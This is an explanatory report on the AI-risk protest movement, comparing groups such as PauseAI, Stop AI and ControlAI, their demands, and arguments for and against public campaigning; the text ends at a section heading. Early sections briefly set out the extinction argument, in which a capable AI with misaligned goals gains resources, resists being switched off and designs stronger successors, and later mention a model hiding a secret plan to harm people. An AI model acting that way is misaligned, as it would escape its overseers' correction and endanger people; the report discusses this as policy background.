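# Grassroots protest about AI risk: the strategy, what it costs organisers, and what the public believes

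## The movement and what it asks for

Grassroots protest about AI risk is a small international movement whose members want companies or governments to stop, or at least slow, the development of increasingly capable AI. It took shape in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its founders fear an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mainly because it could lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Since late 2025, campaigners concerned about jobs, data centres and the power of technology companies have marched with them.

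### Why some people expect extinction

The argument starts from the fact that nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Developers train it on huge amounts of data and then test the result, so they cannot be sure what it will pursue in situations they never tested. If the system becomes better than people at planning, persuasion and research, it will achieve its goal more easily, whatever that goal is, if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. If the goal differs even somewhat from what people want, the system will be in conflict with them without any malice, and people will be the weaker side. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, in which a powerful AI is told to produce as many paperclips as possible and gets rid of humanity along the way.

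Stop AI, one of the protest groups, says the point of no return is when AI can do AI research better than the best human expert. From then on, each system could design a stronger successor, and this might happen too quickly for people to notice a mistake and correct it.

Nobody can measure how likely all this is. A British petition reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. His figure is an expert's judgement, not an estimate based on a record of similar events. The organisers of a planned march in Washington are far more certain. Their page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, is published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which is named after a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares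 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Morgan notes that some experts who take AI seriously as a danger worry more about people misusing it for war or disease than about the machine's own goals.

Protesters disagree about whether anyone can ever make a superintelligence safe, and this affects everything they ask for. PauseAI leaves the question open and wants time to find out. Stop AI says no one can, because no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should build one. That premise is true of any technology, so the conclusion also depends on the claim that humanity could not recover from a single failure.

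### Why they turned to the public

For years most people with these fears followed an inside strategy, seeking influence by working at laboratories and think tanks and advising officials privately. According to Morgan, they were also cautious about campaigning because they worried that nobody would take them seriously.

AI companies are hard to rely on for a slowdown because each fears losing to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leaders of American laboratories as increasingly agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but unable to risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky disputes that the companies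 are stuck. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." PauseAI sides with the employees, saying in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to pause by itself.

That leaves governments acting together, which they will do only if they want to. Da Rui and Fournes make the fullest case for taking the issue to the public in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and antagonise an industry her own government is courting, and no voter has written to her about it. Six months of letters from constituents might get her to act, but a better briefing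 would not. They also report that at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This is one politician's remark, relayed by people who were raising money for this kind of work, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It is now organised in more than 15 countries. Its members protest, write to politicians and run local groups, and its code of conduct forbids them to use violence or break the law. Da Rui and Fournes want its marches to look mainstream because they see a march mainly as a way to show politicians how many people care.

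Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, which is separate from the international organisation PauseAI. According to PauseAI, the US group registered in California in January 2024. Elmore wrote in a comment on its fundraising page that it is separate because it lobbies and must follow American lobbying law closely. Both groups want an international treaty to pause frontier AI, but they differ in tone. Their quarrel is over whether to shame the people who build AI and has little to do with policy. In 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. Readers responding to the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quoted its central principle, "We do not attack their character," which PauseAI tied to its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters thought this absurd, since judging people's character is part of how a society holds them to account. Others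 thought PauseAI had good reason to cut ties, whatever they made of the wording.

Stop AI split off earlier and over a more basic disagreement. Its founders wanted to use civil disobedience (deliberate, public and nonviolent law-breaking in protest), which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI (2025) named Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Derek Allen as the co-founders. They started the group in 2024 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members have blocked and chained the doors of AI companies, and police have arrested some of them for it. Kirchner and Reichstadter are no longer in the group. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Stop AI says it removed both in 2025, but Morgan writes that Reichstadter left amid internal disputes. Under a newer leader, Matthew Hall, Stop AI has begun to talk about surveillance, job loss and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. Hall said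 this was because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

Stop the AI Race is more a series of marches than an organisation. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, helps organise them in San Francisco. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, he counted 13 groups in the coalition for the July 2026 march.

ControlAI's staff brief legislators on extinction risk, and the group rarely marches. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The group also gives supporters tools for writing to their representatives, so it combines inside and outside strategies.

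Pull the Plug is the newcomer, which Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* traces to late 2025. Its two founders are Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its complaints are mostly about present problems: misinformation, surveillance, the use of writers' and artists' work without permission, and the environmental impact of data centres. The group objects to who makes the decisions about AI, and says on its home page that it is neither against technology nor anti-AI.

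Da Rui and Fournes sort this field using a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which "reformers" work inside institutions, "change agents" organise the public and "rebels" force an issue onto the agenda from the margins. They class ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent. They class groups that build on general anti-AI feeling as rebels, and are wary of them. The line between change agents and rebels is less clear in practice. PauseAI UK organised a London march with Pull the Plug in February 2026, reported that the two groups turned out in equal numbers, and called it a great success for coalition building between camps that had long been at odds.

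In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause. PauseAI was founded and held its first protest, outside Microsoft's Brussels office, in May, and there was a protest at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November. In 2024 PauseAI supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit, and Stop AI formed. In 2025 there were protests around the Paris summit in February and hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Pull the Plug also started that year. Events became more frequent in 2026, with the joint London march in February, the first Stop the AI Race march in March, and attacks on OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his home in spring. A second San Francisco march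 and "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September a bill in the US Congress proposed banning superintelligence, and many AI company staff issued public warnings. The "Freeze AI Now" rallies, covered in KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), took place in October. PauseAI marched to Downing Street in November, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026). Pull the Plug's March Against the Machines came next, and the only report of it is a brief one by Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (5 December).

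### The demands side by side

A pause here means an agreed or enforced halt to developing more capable frontier AI until certain conditions are met. Only some of the groups ask for one. The wording of Stop the AI Race's demand comes from *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), PauseAI's from its published proposal (PauseAI, 2024), and ControlAI's from its own account of its work in Westminster.

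| Group | Demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race (Sloan) | The head of each major AI company promises in public to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" | Chief executives, including those of Chinese companies |
| PauseAI | No training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed; a treaty; an international agency to approve training and release | Every member state of the United Nations, with the United States able to start alone |
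| Stop AI | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI and the destruction of existing general-purpose models | The US government first, then China, Russia and the rest |
| ControlAI | Recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national security; in Britain, emergency powers to shut down data centres | National parliaments and governments |
| Pull The Plug | That the state "fund binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions" | The UK government |

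Stop the AI Race has the smallest demand. It requires no law, only a statement from a handful of people, and some have already come close to making one. According to the group, in SFist (2026), the head of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Sloan quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Such a promise is easy to make because it binds nobody until every rival, including Chinese firms, has made it and someone can check who is keeping it. Its value therefore depends on inspection arrangements that company heads cannot set up by themselves. Joseph Miller's PauseAI UK made a similar request at the February march, but as a first step. It wanted chief executives to back a pause publicly so that binding international regulation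 could follow (PauseAI, 2026).

PauseAI's full proposal models the new agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would track specialised chips, visit data centres, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. The proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations, or if developers expect its abilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and companies passed it long ago, so the rule, taken literally, would now stop work on models well behind the most advanced ones as well as on the most advanced. Da Rui and Fournes use a looser phrase, a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", and describe the pause as an instrument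 they would swap for a better one.

Stop AI goes much further. It would break up companies devoted to general-purpose AI, ban AI-generated text and images, and staff a new federal agency only with people who believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible. It would eventually also ban any neural network whose training took more than 10¹² calculations. The group compares that limit to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's 80 teraflops are a speed, 80 trillion calculations per second, while the limit is a total. An ordinary modern laptop can do 10¹² calculations in about a second, so the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use.

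The demand for a citizens' assembly is different because it doesn't specify a policy. Panels of ordinary people would hear from experts and then make decisions that bind the government. A panel might choose a pause, or it might choose faster adoption with better protection for artists, and either would meet Pull the Plug's demand. This lets people who disagree about extinction march together, and the petition that cites Hinton's estimate also calls for an assembly. But an assembly would not guarantee PauseAI a pause.

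*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal before Congress from Sanders and Casar, combines two of these aims. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running with clear rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. If passed, the Act would apply only in the United States.

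### Informing people, making it count, changing policy

Protest can "work" in at least three ways, which campaigners and their critics often treat as one. It can inform people, so that more of them have heard the argument and can say roughly what it is. It can make the issue count politically by raising its salience, which is how much the issue is on people's minds and affects their choices, as distinct from what they tell a pollster who asks about it. It can also change policy, through a law, a treaty or a company commitment that alters what developers do. A march can achieve any one of these and fail at the others, as with the imagined MEP who is fully informed and still does nothing.

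ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about the main obstacle to their goals. ControlAI thinks it is that lawmakers do not know about the problem, and that telling them in person and in plain words brings support that makes the next lawmaker easier to persuade. Da Rui and Fournes think many already know enough but lack a reason to act. More than 110 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits over 10,000 emails from the public with only about five to ten of the signatures. Briefings therefore won most of the support, which is some evidence for ControlAI's view. But signing a statement carries little risk for a politician. A vote on a binding measure would be a harder test, and when that assessment appeared the House had not yet considered the amendment on emergency shutdown powers.

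PauseAI does not claim it can deliver a pause. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for one: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready to use, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They expect PauseAI to help with the mandate, the political will and the crisis response, and leave the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. PauseAI US has still more modest expectations. It campaigns for a treaty but expects most of its good effect to come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible, so it could succeed without getting what it campaigns for. If a moderate law passes, though, it will be hard to tell whether the protesters contributed.

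## Arguments for and against taking AI risk to the public

PauseAI's strategy has several steps. A protest gets journalists to cover AI risk, and the coverage gets more people thinking about it. If enough of those people write to their representatives and vote on the issue, politicians have a constituency to answer to, and governments can then negotiate a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes's argument depends on every step working, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

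### From a march to a treaty

Getting press coverage is the easy part of protesting about AI risk. The London march of February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer, but the BBC and MIT Technology Review both covered it. Da Rui and Fournes report that several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, have illustrated articles about public worry over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause. Some of this attention probably came from novelty, which will wear off. Attention also depends on location. When PauseAI US rallied outside the Capitol in 2026, few people except the participants took much notice, perhaps because there are so many protests in Washington.

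Coverage can raise salience, but the best example came from a resignation, not a protest. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that his Twitter thread had 173 million views within about two weeks, and cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the past year. The London march and two marches in San Francisco took place during that year.

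Da Rui and Fournes, who wrote before this happened, never expected marches to be enough on their own. They borrow the idea of the "moment of the whirlwind" from the movement writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, an event brings in far more people than a movement normally has and briefly makes unlikely policies possible. Only an organisation that already exists can make use of it. This is plausible, but it means the movement's success depends on events it cannot plan, and marches are partly practice for those events.

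Turning public attention into political pressure is harder, because many people who worry about AI never tell a politician. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, recalled that at a first meeting, a politician's staffer said no constituent had ever raised AI. Surveys at the time showed that four-fifths of people were concerned about its downsides. Da Rui and Fournes follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought political leaders take notice of a movement that shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI therefore gives supporters a tool, Activoice, for sending a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. The tool helps the movement show numbers but not much commitment, since a politician can infer little about how someone will vote from an email that took a minute to send.

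Some evidence that legislators respond to public feeling about AI comes from an opponent of movement-building, the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he recounts how 99 US senators voted down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, after Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced popular opposition to it. He thinks the opposition worked because it was plainly spontaneous, and that PauseAI's part in it was tiny. The vote also only blocked a proposal, whereas a treaty would require governments to take new action and sustain it for years against the wishes of a rich industry.

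The last step is mostly assumption. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but argue that AI needs such a constituency because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, raised a more recent counterexample, the US administration's 2026 ban on the AI model Fable, which no visible public campaign had asked for. Fournes replied that he had meant only that governments won't accept a lasting international pause without public pressure. He added that another administration can reverse an overnight decision just as quickly.

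Another difficulty is that PauseAI does not work in the countries where companies develop most frontier AI, mainly the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and by mid-2026 PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia. One reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers started it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that his country has decent relations with both the United States and China. He first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 per cent and has since raised his estimate, though to "nowhere near 50%".

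Public pressure works on the imagined MEP through the fear of losing votes, but the Chinese Communist Party doesn't face an election it could lose. Da Rui and Fournes point to other signs that Beijing might sign: a 2024 party document calling for oversight of AI safety, a 2025 framework that lists loss of control among the risks it tracks, and Chinese scientists who have signed international warnings. These all show concern among officials and experts. If these are the reason for hope, persuading China is a job for diplomats and scientists, which is an inside strategy.

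A chain of steps like this is less likely to succeed than it feels, because the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had an even chance of working once the previous one had worked, the whole plan would succeed one time in sixteen. Campaigners can fairly answer that a one in sixteen chance is worth a great deal if the alternative is extinction. They can also say that the effort is useful even if the plan fails. Fournes says a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk would help many other policies, such as red lines or an international AI agency.

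### Reasons that do not depend on a treaty

Neglect is one such reason. Da Rui and Fournes say that only PauseAI is building this kind of organisation across several continents, although the CeSIA commenter thought ControlAI was too. The first few organisers in a neglected field usually achieve more per person than later ones. The movement also takes little talent from technical research, because many of its organisers could never have done that work. But a field can also be neglected because people considered it and decided it was a bad idea, so neglect justifies a closer look at public campaigning, and the objections still need answers.

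A second reason is that public campaigning may make it easier for respectable people to say they are worried. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who copy each other because a manager who loses money alone goes broke, while one who loses it along with everyone else keeps his clients. A politician who privately fears AI likewise waits for others to speak. If enough serious people say openly that they are worried, the next one risks less by joining them, and privately held views can come out quickly. A demand for a full pause may also make licensing or compulsory testing sound moderate, which PauseAI US is counting on. Something like this happened in September 2026, when, Johnston reports, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace frontier AI. Nobody can tell whether three years of marches had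 made that easier to say.

A public movement could also help AI company employees who are worried about the risks. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted time for safety and security measures to catch up, as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. By September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company as pleading for outside intervention. Both the employees and the company were asking for something only governments can provide, and a movement can give governments a reason to act. It might also make it easier for employees to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Protesters can't replace that money, but they can make sure the next person who does this has support.

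Some protesters are unfriendly to AI company staff. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that when Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore publicly commented "Sellout". In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a PauseAI US employee defended confronting anyone who takes a job at an AI company, including in sales or design. This may put some people off joining, but it is a strange way to treat staff, because their resignations have drawn more public attention to AI risk than any march has.

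### What happens to inside access

Leicht's main worry is that protests will hurt the experts. In Leicht's view, most people, including most politicians, know little about AI safety and will judge it by the protests, because that is the part they will see. Opponents will use each blunder against everyone with similar concerns, particularly where protesters and policy organisations share funders. Something close to this happened after an attack in spring 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, but news outlets still reported the connection.

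Campaigners reply with the example of animal welfare. The Humane League ran social media campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated Tyson's investment in a clean-meat startup. The Humane League's presence gave Tyson an incentive to deal with the more polite Good Food Institute. Researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Leicht accepts that the effect can help if the public can tell moderates and radicals apart. He doubts that this is possible in AI safety, because the field is small and the same donors might fund both. The experiments on disruptive protest discussed later test whether radical groups affect support for moderate ones, but not what happens when the public can't easily distinguish them.

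Fournes says that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI so that they can hold a middle position. That is sensible for them, but it deprives PauseAI of some of the respected supporters it needs. Protesting has not kept PauseAI from reaching politicians in Germany, however. It has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and attended an event there with ControlAI. Officials in Washington, who already watch who funds AI safety work, may be less tolerant of protest.

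Inside strategies have their own credibility problem, because many people find it hard to believe that someone would help build a technology to protect them from it. Researchers who need a company's salary or access to its models also have a reason to keep quiet. Years before the current wave of marches, Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* reported that its readers' most common question about AI safety was why the movement didn't agitate more against AI companies. Agitation can work even when the resulting rules are clumsy. The article mentions Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, which each effectively stopped an industry. People who think those restrictions were mistakes will draw a different lesson from them.

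### Party lines

In 2023 some pause campaigners imagined that Donald Trump might take up their slogan and make it toxic to everyone who disliked him. Instead, on 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, the president called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described him as recasting the debate in starkly personal terms. Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's declaration that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", referring to the philanthropic movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

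If AI risk becomes one party's issue, campaigners will lose the support of the other party's legislators. *The current AI strategic landscape* warns that AI risk could repeat climate politics, with the public and experts on one side and companies and governments on the other, and notes that even successful fights of this kind are slow. That is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

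This doesn't mean the protesters should have stayed at home. Johnston found that attacks on AI safety jumped right after Coxon's resignation, partly because of an essay in which Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Company insiders set off these attacks, and would have done so even if nobody had ever marched. Once a lot of money is at stake in an issue, politicians take sides on it whether or not activists are involved.

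The groups can control how partisan they look. PauseAI tries to use language and choose partners that suit the whole political mainstream, and its conference in the European Parliament had panellists from four political families. PauseAI US asks congressional offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced together. Bannon's part in defeating the moratorium also shows that some on the American right are hostile to AI companies. But a coalition with the founders of left-wing campaigns makes it harder to appear neutral.

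### Simple demands and bad laws

A protest can convey only a short message, while good AI policy keeps changing. Leicht points out that a movement organised around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10²⁵ calculations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. PauseAI's published proposal contains both. He also thinks supporters would resist an update, because people who have marched for a demand tend to see changing it as betrayal.

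Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see deaths falling. There is no such measure for extinction risk, so a campaign could win a law that does nothing for safety and its members wouldn't know. Politicians could take advantage of this by giving voters whatever AI regulation was easiest to pass, and companies could take advantage of it too. Another commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay relayed a warning from a private group chat that industry might co-opt the movement and get rules that entrench the biggest developers. The chat's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an old American regulator that was taken over by the industry it regulated.

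Supporters answer that protesters tell legislators what a law should achieve and leave the wording to legislators and specialists. They also argue that "pause" is hard to misrepresent, since anyone can see whether companies have stopped. Fournes thinks a precise demand protects the movement from capture better than a vague one. His group also guards against capture by requiring each national chapter to sign a charter, and the central organisation can take the PauseAI name away from a chapter.

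He is right that "regulate AI" would be easier to hijack. But the demand doesn't specify which models it covers, and PauseAI's answer went out of date. Da Rui and Fournes have moved to looser wording without visible revolt, which slightly weakens Leicht's argument. However, their movement is small, and its core members follow the subject closely. The mass movement they want would find it harder to change course.

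### Whether a pause would make things worse

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is the best-known case that the pause the movement wants would increase the danger from AI. Belrose argues that researchers make AI safe by testing methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would leave them with old models. She cites the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling general AI to experiment on, and thinks their theorising achieved very little.

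She next argues that unused computing power would build up during a pause, because most proposals would stop the training of bigger models but not the improvement of chips. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Specialists call this build-up a hardware overhang. If the pause then ended suddenly, companies could use all of it at once, and AI would improve in a jump instead of gradually, which would leave the least time to catch mistakes.

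Belrose also expects that any pause governments adopted would leave out some countries. AI work and the researchers who care least about safety would move to countries with looser rules, and other researchers would continue illegally on computers rented abroad. A global pause would avoid this, but she thinks the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent world tyranny, which is also an existential risk.

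The first argument is weaker now, because models are so far beyond GPT-4 that researchers would have plenty to study if development stopped today. That wouldn't be true if governments applied PauseAI's GPT-4 limit literally. The overhang is still a problem. PauseAI would have inspectors track specialised chips, but that wouldn't stop the chips from improving. Regulators could spread out the jump by raising the permitted amount of computing in small scheduled steps, but Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule. Even if they did, she says, the hardware legally available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

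Da Rui and Fournes more or less accept Belrose's point about the countries left out, because they say they ask for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". PauseAI's 2024 proposal was less strict and allowed the United States to start alone. One of Belrose's critics defended a national pause as a stop-gap until international rules were ready. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't make those rules appear, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if they never did. Anyone who would accept a national pause as a first step needs to answer that question.

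These arguments rest on a disagreement about how well safety research is going. Belrose thinks it is going well. Developers can read and adjust every number inside a model, which no parent can do with a child's brain, and she believes training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people. If she is right, a delay would add serious risks for little benefit. PauseAI's members think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so they consider almost any extra time worthwhile.

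### Hype, money and manufactured panic

Some critics think the protesters are advertising for the AI companies, because people will assume that a product powerful enough to end the world can also handle ordinary office work. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Researchers have tested a related complaint, that this story draws attention away from present harms, in experiments described later.

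Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the objection that warnings about AI risk are marketing by arguing that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a sincere warning can still impress investors. Protesters can reply that they are asking governments to stop the product, which would make little sense as advertising.

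Writers on both the right and the left have suggested that somebody is paying for the panic about AI. From the right, Eastman (2026) made this accusation about the September marches in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. From the left, Talking Points Memo raised a similar suspicion in the title of *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Goertzel (2026) makes a more specific claim in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He thinks Coxon was sincere, but says Coxon belonged to a network of people with fears about AI before he worked at an AI company, and that the network helped him time and publicise his exit.

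Groups are paying to influence what the public thinks about AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a polemical Chinese article, says the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key American states. It says that Build American AI, which opposes regulation, paid creators $5,000 for an optimistic post and had more than $140 million in political money behind it. It also repeats the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's account of turning down a paid offer to tell her viewers, from a prewritten script, that AI would kill everyone. She never learned who was paying.

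Johnston makes the same charge against AI safety's critics. He gathered more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety and found that many came from accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups connected to the industry. He admits that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties. Because he started from accounts that were making these attacks, his collection can show that industry figures took part, but not how much of the public's scepticism they caused.

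Who paid for a warning affects whether protest can influence politicians, though not whether the warning is true, because a march or a letter is supposed to show politicians what voters care about. Leicht wrote a year before the September backlash that politicians treat a movement's members as a sign of what many others think, and are not after their 5,000 votes. That sign is much weaker if organisers recruited and placed the members. Suspicion could then spread to people who wrote in unprompted. PauseAI has very little money by the standards of either side in this fight, but critics could easily cite its one-minute email tool as a sign that its support is manufactured. Its best defence is members who turn up in person and whom a politician's staff come to know by name.

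### Who marches with whom

Most people who dislike AI have reasons other than the risk of extinction. Marchers in London talked to Transformer's reporter about stolen artwork, data centres and their water use, and the damage AI might do to people's ability to think. One speaker, an academic who had won a court case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. Fournes presented this variety as a strength, telling the crowd that such different people had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

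PauseAI mostly gains more protesters. Its protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. The other groups gain an ally with an international network and a demand that would also cover their complaints, since a pause would stop new models from making those problems worse. Lurken, of Pull the Plug, thinks both camps have good points and need each other to have any effect.

Leicht expects the broader grievances to take over because they are easier to explain and act on, and he thinks a movement built on them will end up opposing big companies in general. A comment from David, a director of PauseAI Australia, gives this some support. He estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. His chapter responds by steering every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

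That discipline may have slipped in London. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk on the march, but a marcher who shares that fear complained in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning it. There were several speeches, so both accounts can be true. The same person said the risk was also missing from PauseAI campaigns to contact British MPs, which is more serious because the message was supposed to be clearest there.

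The marcher also disputed Da Rui and Fournes's claim that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly after the march. The marcher said that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organising groups had settled on the demand for a pause beforehand. A musician at the march told Transformer that he wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI, which is a different demand from a pause.

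PauseAI's alliances carry a practical risk. Governments could satisfy most of its allies one at a time without slowing frontier AI at all. They could ensure artists are paid for their work, move a data centre away from residents who object to it, offer workers retraining or compensation, and agree to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Each group would then have good reason to stop protesting, leaving the people worried about extinction with roughly the numbers they started with.

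Campaigners disagree about whether to ally with other causes. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes politics that AI safety can't avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East. It argues that each opinion of the second kind loses the trust of people who might have agreed about AI. This is a strong argument against adopting a general left-wing platform, but a weaker one against marching with illustrators, whose complaint is also about AI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* instead proposes a coalition against concentrated power, recruiting through unions, churches and town halls, and among groups such as the anti-Trump movement No Kings. That could bring in far more people, but it would also make it much easier for Trump's supporters to dismiss the movement.

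Leicht would rather have separate small organisations, each speaking for one group of people. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on AI by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes another possibility, in which the different groups meet regularly until they find one shared aim. Many people in the field doubt that they would.

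PauseAI is wary of general anti-AI feeling and won't ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence. But in 2026 it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which started with employment and led on to extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* defends that order, arguing that ControlAI could open with extinction because it was talking to parliamentarians in private, but that ordinary people will only write letters and vote about something that already affects their lives. The French chapter's version of the campaign produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, though da Rui and Fournes don't report how many mentioned extinction.

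## What studies of other movements say about protest

AI protests are too recent and too small to show up in election results, so the best evidence on whether protest works comes from other movements. Some of it comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside researchers' control lets them compare groups much as they would in an experiment. Other researchers ran experiments themselves, usually by having people read about a protest and asking what they thought of it. The studies most relevant to AI, which cover protests against other technologies, are also the least rigorous.

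### Rain and the Tea Party

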